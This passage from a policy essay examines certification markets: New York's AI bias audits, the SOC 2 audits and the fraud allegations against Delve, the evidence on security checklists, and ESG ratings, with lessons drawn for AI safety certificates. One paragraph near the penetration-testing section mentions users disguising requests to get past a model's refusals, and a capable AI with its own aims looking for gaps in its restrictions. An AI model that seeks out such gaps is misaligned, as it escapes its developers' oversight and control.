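Lawmakers can also fix much of what went wrong. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard machine-readable format, and a ban on replacing old reports with new ones. The city could go further and require employers that claim an exemption to file a short explanation, so that the absence of a posted audit would no longer be ambiguous. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better. The law has already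 produced a group of working auditors and an open dataset of their results, neither of which existed in this form before.

The vendors, which build the tools and hold much of the data, would be harder to regulate. Many have their headquarters outside New York, and Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate only the employers within its jurisdiction.

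## Cybersecurity certificates: SOC 2, the Delve allegations and the evidence on breaches

New York had to threaten employers with fines to get bias audits. Many small software companies, by contrast, pay for a cybersecurity audit that no law requires, because large customers won't sign a contract without it. The audit, called SOC 2, ends in an accountant's report on how a company protects the data it handles. Large customers have pressed companies to get it for about fifteen years, and defenders of AI bundles hope that deployers will put the same kind of pressure on the companies that supply their models. SOC 2 audits have become routine, and many sellers now compete on speed and price. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused one of them, the startup Delve, of producing fake reports for hundreds of customers.

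### From payroll audits to security reports

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. When a company pays another firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor needs to know whether the payroll firm's figures are reliable. In 1992 the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, issued a standard called SAS 70, which let one auditor examine the payroll firm and write a report that its clients' auditors could all use, instead of each visiting the firm themselves.

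Data centres and software companies later began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of security. The standard was poorly suited to this, because it concerned controls that affect clients' financial statements, and the company under audit chose its own objectives. Gartner warned in 2010 that a SAS 70 report did not prove security, continuity or privacy compliance. The following year the AICPA split the work into SOC 1, which kept the financial purpose, and SOC 2, which covered technology customers' concerns, such as security.

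Every SOC 2 audit covers security. The company being audited can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA publishes the criteria, but the company chooses its own controls to meet them.

Suppose a company states that it removes departing employees' access within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether that control is well designed and in place on a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor checks whether it worked over a period, usually three months to a year. The auditor might pick 20 people who left and compare each person's last day with the day they lost access. If two of them could still log in a month later, the auditor should list the exception and decide whether it is serious enough to change the overall opinion.

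Software can collect much of this evidence, but only an independent firm of licensed accountants can give the opinion, as Mondaq's *SOC 2 isn’t a software feature, it’s an independent attestation* points out. The AICPA says the report is not a certification, but companies still advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", and a busy customer may check only for the badge.

### Why speed and price became selling points

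A young company can lose a sale because it lacks a SOC 2 report. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, described how the compliance vendor Scytale hired billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week to make this point to startups. In *Scaling AI-native compliance*, Delve's lead investor, Insight Partners, explains why it bought a stake and describes founders' complaint that compliance takes several months and tens of thousands of dollars, and that their engineers work through policy checklists when they could be building the product.

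Software companies such as Vanta and Drata sell platforms to reduce that work. The platforms connect to a customer's cloud accounts, check settings, store policies and pass the evidence to an auditor. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Vanta had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue. That is about three-fifths of what Gartner expected all organisations to spend on AI governance in 2026.

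Automation can improve an audit. A program can check every laptop every day, whereas an auditor might look at a few dozen once a year. The AICPA welcomes such tools, but in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a podcast from its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, it objects to vendors that try to automate the whole service and promise quick results at very low flat rates.

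The AICPA's concern predates the Delve affair. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, described software vendors that had become the first point of contact for clients seeking SOC 2 work. An audit firm that depends on a vendor for referrals has reason to accept the vendor's timetable. Some leaders in the field feared that such firms would treat the audit as a checklist and skip the deeper assessment, and they were already worried about reports that looked like boilerplate.

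The economics of credence goods predicts this kind of competition. The startup buys the report mainly to close a deal. The large customer relies on the report but doesn't choose the auditor, and may not read it. If neither examines the work, a careful auditor will struggle to justify a higher fee.

### What the anonymous investigation alleged

Two MIT students dropped out to found Delve in 2023. It promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance in days, and in July 2025 it raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that one of the founders told Inc. magazine in January 2026 that the company had more than 1,000 customers.

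On 18 March 2026 an author using the name DeepDelver published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a long article accusing the company Delve of fraud. DeepDelver claimed to work for a former client and to have compared notes with people at other clients. The article alleged that Delve gave customers invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions, and used audit firms that signed the results without checking them.

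According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $13,000 during the sales call. When the customer said it was considering a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 (an international security standard) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The customer later found policies, a risk assessment and minutes of board meetings already filled in on the platform. DeepDelver says staff could get through these forms by clicking "accept". The platform also offered a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the customer had done any of the work.

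The company was partly to blame. DeepDelver admits that colleagues adopted policies they knew were inaccurate, because they had no time to rewrite them, and then said nothing when Delve's software repeated the false claims to customers.

The main evidence comes from a leak. In December 2025 somebody emailed several hundred Delve clients that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver and others analysed 575 files from the leak and searched them for identical wording. The files were 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of which were the more demanding Type II.

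| Wording in the leaked reports | Reports that contained it |
|---|---|
| A sentence about security software that scans devices automatically | 493 of 494 |
| An ungrammatical sentence about company-wide security policies | 492 of 494 |
| No security incidents during the audit period, with the same word missing each time | 259 of 259 (Type II) |
| No significant changes in people, roles or responsibilities | 259 of 259 (Type II) |
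| No customers who left | 259 of 259 (Type II) |

The figure of 493 out of 494 therefore comes from a search for one sentence. It shows that nearly all the reports shared a template, but customers of the same platform may well adopt the same controls and describe them in the same words.

The last three rows are harder to explain because they concern events. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for the whole period, the chance that none of them lost a customer would be about 1 in 600,000.

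An innocent explanation is still possible. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports. A draft could contain standard wording that the auditor would correct after testing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors didn't correct it, and points to drafts that included test results and a final opinion before the client had described its business. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from IANS Research, summarizes the allegations and adds that some conclusions supposedly appeared before the observation period had ended. Settling the matter would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

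### Delve's denial and its later apology

Delve rejected the accusations two days later. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said it does not issue audit reports. It said it gives auditors a draft and access to the evidence, and independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. Delve called the overlap between reports a normal result of shared standards, and described the pre-filled minutes and policies as templates that customers must review and change.

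In a second, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve would remove audit firms that did not meet those standards, stop any automation that touched the audit process, and offer every active customer a free new audit and penetration test. The statement does not concede fraud, but it fits poorly with the first one, which had described the firms in Delve's network as established and accredited.

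Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and used it for a smear campaign. Sherry noted speculation that the author might be connected to a competitor. Such a connection would be more relevant to the author's motives than to whether the auditors did their work.

### How investors, customers and plaintiffs reacted

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One founder described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Hills reported in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve and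 later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

Several customers left or ordered new checks. Sherry reported that Lovable, which makes software for building apps with AI, had already moved to Vanta in late 2025. Wispr Flow, a dictation company, ran an internal audit, found gaps between its policies and what it did, and hired Drata. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, brought in an independent auditor. Wispr Flow's audit finding is the most informative of these responses because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failings, but it does not show who caused the gaps.

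A security breach at another Delve customer, LiteLLM, made the dispute more serious. LiteLLM makes software that lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface, and Delve had handled its earlier SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the software, which were designed to steal passwords and other credentials and were available for about 40 minutes. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner in its release process. LiteLLM also said that a shared computing environment and permanent release credentials made the damage worse.

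Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was one of the companies affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor. A weakness at a small supplier had therefore affected companies that train frontier models, in a supply chain where security reports were supposed to provide confidence.

ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, describes an amended class action complaint of 5 April 2026, in federal court in Texas, against Mercor, Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. The plaintiffs allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's credentials. Mercor was not a Delve customer, so the plaintiffs would have to connect Delve's work for LiteLLM to harm suffered by Mercor's contractors. Between 1 and 7 April, other plaintiffs filed four more lawsuits over the breach. As of December 2026, the claims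 against Delve were unproven, with no known judgment or settlement.

A rigorous SOC 2 audit probably would not have prevented the LiteLLM attack. A careful auditor might have questioned the permanent credentials, but the attack started in a scanner that another company maintained. LiteLLM still needed a report that customers would accept, whether or not it would help prevent another attack. It hired Vanta and an independent auditor to replace the old report, and announced the new one in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

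### Who checks the auditors

Accountancy firms in the United States review each other's work under an AICPA programme. After the Delve allegations, the AICPA told reviewers to pay closer attention to SOC 2. Carl Mayes, its vice president for ethics and firm quality, said some firms were relying too heavily on outside platforms without applying their own judgement, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

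Reviewers may now compare several of an audit firm's SOC 2 reports, often about five. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* explains that identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients can indicate that an audit broke professional standards. Comparing reports is a sensible response to the alleged problem, because a reviewer reading five side by side would have a good chance of noticing if every report from a firm contained the same unlikely conclusions.

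Customers can't easily make the same comparison, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and a customer usually sees only those of its own suppliers. Researchers could criticise New York's bias audits because employers had to post them, whereas outsiders learned about the similarities in Delve's reports only through a leak. An AI certificate that keeps its assessments private would have the same weakness. The certifier could reduce it by giving a researcher confidential access to all the assessments, so that the researcher could report copied conclusions without revealing any company's details.

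### Do security checklists prevent breaches?

An honest SOC 2 report can still fail to make anyone safer. This is hard to study because the reports are confidential, so researchers can't easily match companies' audit results to later breaches. There is better evidence on other security checklists.

Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the company's devices.

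There are technical reasons to expect these controls to help. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) assessed how 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet would affect small companies' networks with and without the controls. The controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of the vulnerabilities. The study considered attackers using widely available tools and assumed that a company had really put the controls in place.

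The insurance evidence is more striking but harder to interpret. In 2024 the British government reported that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls made 92% fewer insurance claims. But careful companies are more likely to seek the certificate, and they would probably have made fewer claims anyway.

An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose the certificate has no effect on claims. Each year, 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim. Careful companies make up 90% of those with the certificate but 10% of those without it.

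- With the certificate: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
- Without the certificate: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

Certified companies would make 79% fewer claims even though the certificate had no effect. The British figure is therefore compatible with either a large benefit or a fairly small one. An insurer could narrow the range by comparing the same companies before and after certification, and by matching them with uncertified companies of similar size, industry and claims history.

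Companies that had little choice about certification provide a better clue. St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the small advice firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Selection is a weaker explanation here because the firms were required to certify. But the company that imposed the rule also made the before-and-after comparison, and other security changes in the same period could account for part of the fall.

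Few British companies have faced such a demand. Ten years after Cyber Essentials launched, only about 3% of businesses in the government's 2024 survey of cybersecurity breaches said they followed it. The certificate is cheap and appears useful, but that was not enough to make it spread widely, which strengthens the case for attaching catastrophic-risk checks to something customers already demand. The October 2026 pairing of AIUC-1 with SOC 2 will test that approach.

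### What payment-card rules added

Payment-card rules are enforced much more strongly. Since 2004 the card companies have required businesses that handle card data to follow a common standard, PCI DSS. It has twelve main requirements, and a business that ignores them can face penalties from its bank.

Verizon, which both assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that in ten years it had not found a single breached company that was fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators who know that an attacker got in will look for the control that failed, and in a large company they can nearly always find one. A company that passed its assessment can therefore be judged non-compliant after a breach, which makes it almost impossible for breaches to count against the standard.

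The same Verizon research found that only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. The assessor may have described a company's controls accurately on the day, but staff then changed settings, added computers and stopped doing routine checks.

Target, the American retailer, is the best-known example. Its chief executive said that it had passed a payment-card assessment in September 2013. Within weeks, attackers began stealing card numbers, eventually taking about 40 million. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (US Senate Commerce Committee staff, 2014) found that the attackers had used credentials stolen from a contractor, and that Target appeared not to have responded to several automated warnings from a detection tool it had bought.

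Chip cards, a narrower measure, have a clearer record. Criminals used to copy the magnetic stripe on a card to make a counterfeit, which chips make much harder. From October 2015, the American card networks charged the cost of most counterfeit fraud in shops to whichever party had not adopted chips. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had upgraded. Total fraud fell by much less, because fraudsters shifted towards online purchases, where the chip gives no protection. Still, the rule targeted one common crime with a control that directly blocked it, and shops that did nothing paid for the losses.

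### Hospitals that bought security and hospitals that used it

Research on American hospitals deals most directly with checkbox compliance. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches, to learn why some bought security technology and still lost patients' data.

They base their explanation on the difference between substantive adoption, in which staff make a technology part of their daily work, and symbolic adoption, in which a hospital buys it largely to look responsible. They sorted hospitals into two groups with a statistical model, using how each hospital's breach risk changed over time and characteristics such as size and ownership. The hospitals they classed as symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and unconnected to a university.

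Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better at the substantive adopters than at the symbolic ones, and the benefit took time to appear. Breaches were also more likely at the symbolic adopters. This supports the worry that a purchase can satisfy an outside demand without changing what staff do. But the researchers inferred symbolic adoption from a hospital's characteristics, without observing its staff. A small hospital might get less from its software because it has one overworked technician, even if its managers care about security.

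The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they formally attested that they met a list of standards, some of them on data protection. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. Matching reduces the selection problem, though hospitals can still differ in ways the data do not record.

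Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first, perhaps because staff were learning a new system or had become better at noticing mistakes, and later fell. The researchers found no effect on malicious breaches by insiders, who can use their legitimate access to steal records while complying with every item on the list.

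In *Proactive versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), Kwon and Johnson found that healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested after one. The benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had forced the investment. A requirement can lead organisations to act when they would otherwise have done nothing, as it did at St. James's Place, but the average new adopter may benefit less from the control than those that adopted it voluntarily.

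These results make sense if we separate common attacks from determined ones. Suppose a building has twenty doors and the owner locks nineteen. A thief who tries one door at random fails 95% of the time and may move on to another building, but a thief who tries all twenty always gets in. Similarly, basic controls can prevent many common attacks, especially if most companies adopt them, but they offer little protection to a company that a skilled attacker has targeted.

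The same difference applies to the catastrophic-risk part of an AI certificate. If the chemistry tutor in the earlier example refuses obvious requests for a nerve-agent recipe, it will stop some careless or impulsive users. A trained chemist might disguise the request in a hundred ways, and only one has to work. A capable model with aims of its own would pose a similar problem, because it could look for anything its developers had forgotten to restrict. Evidence that basic security controls reduce insurance claims gives little reason for more confidence in either case.

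### Penetration testing beside the checklists

Penetration testing deals more directly with determined attackers. An automated scan compares a system with a list of known flaws, while a human tester can combine several minor flaws, guess how staff will behave and keep trying. The practice is older than the commercial checklists. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes how a US Air Force team broke into an operating system that had some of the best security of its time.

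Compliance later gave the testers a larger market. The payment-card standard requires many companies to commission a penetration test at least once a year and after significant changes. Many retailers would probably not have paid for one otherwise. The SOC 2 criteria mention penetration testing as one way to evaluate controls. They don't require it, but large customers often ask for a test as well.

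A buyer who needs only proof that a test took place has little reason to pay for a good one. In an extreme case, Delve reportedly offered a 200-hour penetration test as part of a $6,000 package. Even if the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work had cost nothing, that would leave at most $30 an hour for the testers. DeepDelver says the customer never received the test, because Delve told it that an automated vulnerability scan was enough. If this account is accurate, Delve replaced the difficult work with something much cheaper under the same name. The credence-goods model predicts this for the part of a package that buyers find hardest to judge.

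Banking regulators have preserved a more demanding form of security testing. Under CBEST, which the Bank of England introduced in 2014, testers study the attackers most likely to target a particular bank, then imitate their attacks on its live systems. The regulator helps decide what the test must cover and sees the results. The bank gets a list of weaknesses to fix but no certificate to advertise. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial companies selected by regulators to undergo similar tests, generally every three years.

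Companies seeking compliance therefore seem to have paid for a lot of basic penetration testing, while the hardest tests have depended on regulators who wanted to know the results. There is little direct evidence that checklists displaced good testing across the market. No one has tracked what companies spent on skilled testers before and after they bought SOC 2, and a startup that buys a cheap scan today might have bought no testing at all in the past.

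Some ordinary customers also want more than the SOC 2 report. DeepDelver writes that many large buyers never opened the company's report, but others asked to see the penetration test. The company had none, and it lost several deals while its staff tried to do the missing security work.

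## ESG ratings and funds: what happened when separate concerns became one score

A company that wants a SOC 2 report chooses and pays its own auditor, which explains many of the weaknesses in that market. ESG ratings differ in that investors usually pay for them. The ratings judge companies on environmental, social and governance criteria, such as carbon emissions, the treatment of workers and the independence of the board. Rating agencies combine information on all three areas into a single score. Investors have used these scores for decades, so they provide better evidence than any AI certificate yet can of what happens to a serious risk inside a combined score.

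### Who sells the ratings and who pays

The first ESG rating agency, Eiris, opened in 1983 (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, *Aggregate Confusion*, 2022). Its early customers were specialised investors, including religious groups that did not want to profit from certain businesses. As demand grew, large financial data companies such as MSCI, Moody's and S&P Global bought the early agencies. By 2020, 3,038 investors with more than $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information in their decisions.

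Berg and colleagues point out that because investors pay for ESG ratings, companies can't shop around for the most generous one as they can with credit ratings. ESG ratings therefore show which problems remain when the company being rated doesn't pay the rater.

### How an average hides a severe risk

Most ESG scores are close to a weighted average. In this invented example, a company pollutes heavily but has an excellent board:

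| Category | Score out of 100 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Social | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| Governance | 95 | 40% | 38 |

The polluter's total is 62, so it ranks above a competitor that scores 60 in every category. If the polluter's climate score fell to zero, it would lose only three more points.

The average also affects what the company does next. Suppose a new board committee would raise the company's governance score by 5 points for $50,000, and cleaner factories would raise its climate score by 5 points for $5 million. The committee would add 2 points to the total and the factories would add 1.5, so a manager whose bonus depends on the rating will choose the committee.

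Stricter formulas keep a company from fully making up for a terrible result in one area with good results elsewhere. If the rating were the lowest of the three scores, the polluter would get 10 and its competitor 60. A weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give the polluter about 44 and the competitor 60. Another option is to require a minimum score in each category.

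AIUC-1 avoids this problem because a company can't offset a failed mandatory requirement by doing well on another. Its weakness is that companies have to do little to meet its requirements on catastrophic harm. But a governance platform that reports the percentage of controls a company has completed does have the problem, because that percentage is an average. A company that completed 48 of 50 controls and skipped the only two on weapons would be 96% complete.

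Published grades for AI companies can have the same problem. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling much more capable systems. The institute publishes the separate grades, so readers of the index can see the difference, but readers of a headline that gives only the overall grade can't.

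### Why six agencies disagreed

Berg and colleagues compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99. A company in the top 10% at one ESG agency could be below average at another.

To find out why, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts.

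| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying, another does not | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

The exact split depends on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

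Some of the measurement disagreements are hard to excuse. Public records show whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the agencies' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

The researchers also found a "rater effect", or halo effect. An agency that gave a company a good score in one category tended to give it good scores in others, and this explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that each analyst covers a company instead of a subject, so a good general impression influences every score. Another is that some agencies give a low score whenever a company leaves a question blank, which favors companies with enough staff to fill in questionnaires.

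### Why measurement matters most for AI safety scores

An investor who dislikes an agency's weights can choose new ones, and can check the agency's list of categories to see if it leaves out an issue such as lobbying. When agencies disagree over measurement, the problem is harder to fix, because the investor has to find out which agency is right about the company.

Suppose three agencies score an AI developer on the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon. The first checks whether the developer has published a policy. The second counts how often the model refuses a list of dangerous requests. The third pays biologists to spend two weeks trying to get useful help from it. All three could report a score for "biological risk" and give it the same weight, yet a developer with a good policy and a dangerous model would do well with the first agency and badly with the third. A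 customer who saw only the scores could not tell which to believe.

Combining categories can also make a rating look more reliable than its parts. The agencies' scores for water and energy had average correlations of 0.36 and 0.38, but their overall environmental scores correlated at 0.53 on average, because some of the differences cancelled out. Two AI ratings could agree quite well overall while disagreeing completely about catastrophic risk, especially if most of their categories covered privacy and security.

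Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG ratings still contain useful information despite the disagreement, particularly about stock returns. They oppose forcing all agencies to use one standard rating, because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. *Aggregate Confusion* recommends that companies disclose comparable data and that agencies match their indicators to a common list of categories. An AI regulator could likewise standardise the test results that developers must disclose and let assessors compete over how to interpret them.

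### What fund managers did after signing up

Thousands of investors have signed the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which the United Nations helped launch in 2006. Signatories promise to consider ESG issues when they invest and to use their influence as shareholders. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, examined what American fund managers did after signing. They followed 448 actively managed funds, run by 86 firms, for six quarters before and after.

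Customers responded to a fund's signing by investing more. The quarterly flow of new money rose by 4.9% of the fund's assets, or about $49 million for a $1 billion fund.

The funds' investments hardly changed. Kim and Yoon calculated an ESG score for each fund by averaging the scores of its shares, weighted by value. On MSCI's scale of 0 to 10, the average fund's score fell by 0.04 after signing, which is small enough to be due to chance. Scores from two other agencies did not improve either. The managers did not buy better-rated companies or sell worse ones, and the companies they held did not improve. The managers also voted more often with company management on social issues.

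Kim and Yoon found that signatories had been doing no better than similar funds before they signed, so a strong starting point does not explain why they improved so little. Only the funds that Kim and Yoon classed as quantitative improved, and their gains were small. These funds may find it easier to add an ESG score to a formula for choosing shares.

Firms also risked little by doing nothing. A senior executive signed the declaration, and the firm paid a modest fee and reported publicly on its activities. The PRI introduced minimum requirements in 2018 with a two-year grace period, and removed no firms for failing to meet them until 2020, after the period the study covers.

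This data would not capture private conversations with companies, and the ESG scores are unreliable. Kim and Yoon acknowledge in the published version (2023) that their measures may miss some real efforts. But they used three agencies' scores, voting records and counts of serious controversies, and none showed a clear improvement. The result resembles checkbox compliance, in that a public promise brought in customers but there were few visible changes in conduct.

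### Whether buyers pay for more impact

Fund managers have little reason to do more than earn a sustainability label if their customers reward the label alone. *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether customers do this, using experienced Dutch investors. Each participant chose repeatedly between an ordinary fund and a sustainable one as the fees changed, which showed how much extra they would pay for the sustainable fund. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly selected participants according to their answers.

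Half the participants saw a sustainable fund that saved 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the other half saw one that saved 5 tonnes. The main analysis covered 196 people.

| What the better fund offered | Small advantage | Ten times the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon savings | €42.49 | €48.78 |
| Higher past returns | €12.82 | €121.22 |

The figures are the average extra fee participants would pay on a €1,000 investment. They offered about 15% more for ten times the carbon savings, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate group chose between funds with different past returns and offered more than nine times as much for ten times the advantage, so the method could detect people who cared about quantity. Participants had also understood the carbon figures, since 95% could recall them exactly.

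Heeb and colleagues repeated the experiment with wealthy, experienced investors who specialise in investments with a social benefit, and found them just as insensitive to the amount. Rodemeier's *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* found a similar pattern among online supermarket customers, who bought carbon offsets but would not pay more when each offset saved more carbon.

Buyers of AI services might behave the same way. In the earlier bundling example, the seller could save money by replacing its catastrophic-risk tests with a questionnaire. If customers pay for a certificate labeled as covering catastrophic risk, regardless of how well it does so, the seller can make the switch without losing revenue, even if it discloses the change. The credence-goods model applies when customers can't tell the tests from the questionnaire, but these customers can tell and still won't pay more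 for the tests.

Companies may be more careful than individuals, because a procurement department has to justify its spending. Presentation also matters. When Heeb and colleagues showed both sustainable funds side by side, participants offered 28% more for the one with ten times the impact. That is far from proportional, but it suggests certificates should show levels of assurance side by side, so customers can see what the cheaper level leaves out.

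Investors also overestimate what the label achieves. For *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (2025), Heeb, Kölbel and Weder asked 2,101 German retail investors and 182 academic experts about a typical green fund. The median investor thought investing €10,000 in it would offset 10% of an average person's carbon footprint. The experts' median was 2%, and their most common answer was zero.

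Investors mostly thought about whether the companies in the fund were good for the climate, while experts asked whether buying the fund would change what those companies did. It might not, because the money usually goes to whoever sold the shares. A bank that chooses a certified chatbot could make a similar mistake to the investors'. The chatbot may be safer than its rivals, but buying it makes AI safer only if the purchase causes some developer to do more safety work.

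After learning what the experts thought, investors reduced the annual fee they would pay from 0.61% to 0.47%, but most still preferred the green fund. They also ranked the fund as more effective than voting for a party that prioritises climate action, which the experts ranked first. This does not show that owning a green fund weakens support for regulation.

### Evidence that ESG did some good

ESG's clearest success is disclosure. The number of companies publishing sustainability reports rose from fewer than 30 in the early 1990s to more than 7,000 in 2014, according to *Corporate Sustainability* (Khan, Serafeim and Yoon, 2015). Investor demand probably contributed, along with regulation and public pressure. Much of the research that criticises ESG relies on data that agencies began collecting because investors would pay for it.

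Disclosure can also change what companies do. Britain began requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) found that the affected companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to a comparison group of European firms. The rule required every listed company to report one measurable figure, so this result supports compulsory disclosure of a specific risk more than it supports a combined score.

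Khan and colleagues also argued that it matters which issues a company works on. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a nonprofit, lists the issues likely to affect companies' finances in each industry. Khan and colleagues called these issues "material" and the rest "immaterial", and applied the lists to 2,307 American companies. Companies that did well on material issues had higher stock returns over the following year than those that did badly. Returns were highest for companies that did well on material issues and poorly on immaterial ones.

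Berchicci and King cast doubt on Khan and colleagues' estimate, which would otherwise be a good argument against broad bundles because it suggests that companies gain most by concentrating on a few important issues. In *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality*, they reproduced the estimate, tested how far it depended on the researchers' choices about method, and concluded that it was a statistical artefact. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes the link Berchicci and King found between sustainability and returns as weaker and more complicated than Khan and colleagues had suggested.

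Even if the original result were right, it would only show a benefit to shareholders. A rating agency that counted only financially material issues might give a frontier developer's work on catastrophic risk less weight than its data protection, just as an insurer whose policy caps its losses would.

### The backlash against the combined label

ESG became a political target in the United States from about 2021. That year Texas passed a law restricting state business with financial firms it judged to be boycotting fossil fuel companies. In May 2022 S&P removed the electric car maker Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG index, partly over working conditions and the handling of crashes linked to its driver-assistance system, but kept the oil company ExxonMobil. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called ESG a scam. In 2023 Florida told managers of public money to consider only financial factors. That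 June, Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, said he had stopped using the term because people had politicised it.

The Tesla decision shows how a combined score can lose public trust even if the agency follows its own rules. Many people assumed the index was about the climate, so the decision looked absurd to them. Separate scores could have shown that Tesla did well on its products' emissions and badly on its treatment of workers.

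The combined label also meant that an attack on one part affected the rest. Someone who opposed diversity targets could campaign against "ESG", and a fund focused only on carbon emissions would be harmed too. But it is hard to say how much the bundling contributed, because the Texas law was meant to protect the oil and gas industry, which would have had reason to fight climate investing under any name.

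The closest parallel in AI is the White House's 2025 instruction to cut diversity and climate change from the NIST framework. Catastrophic-risk work could lose support if voters see it as part of a disputed programme on fairness. Bias audits could also lose support if opponents of AI regulation attack the whole package over predictions of human extinction.

### What the EU now requires of ESG ratings

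The European Union has kept ESG ratings and decided to supervise the agencies that issue them. Its regulation has applied since 2 July 2026, and Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources* says existing providers had until 2 November to apply for authorisation. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises providers directly, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a notice from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

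The regulation still allows a combined score. When the Council of the EU announced the political agreement on the law in February 2024, it said that agencies could provide separate environmental, social and governance ratings. An agency that issues a single rating must state how much weight each of the three receives. In the example of the polluter with the excellent board, an investor would learn that climate had a 30% weight in the score of 62, but would still need the separate climate score to see that the company got 10.

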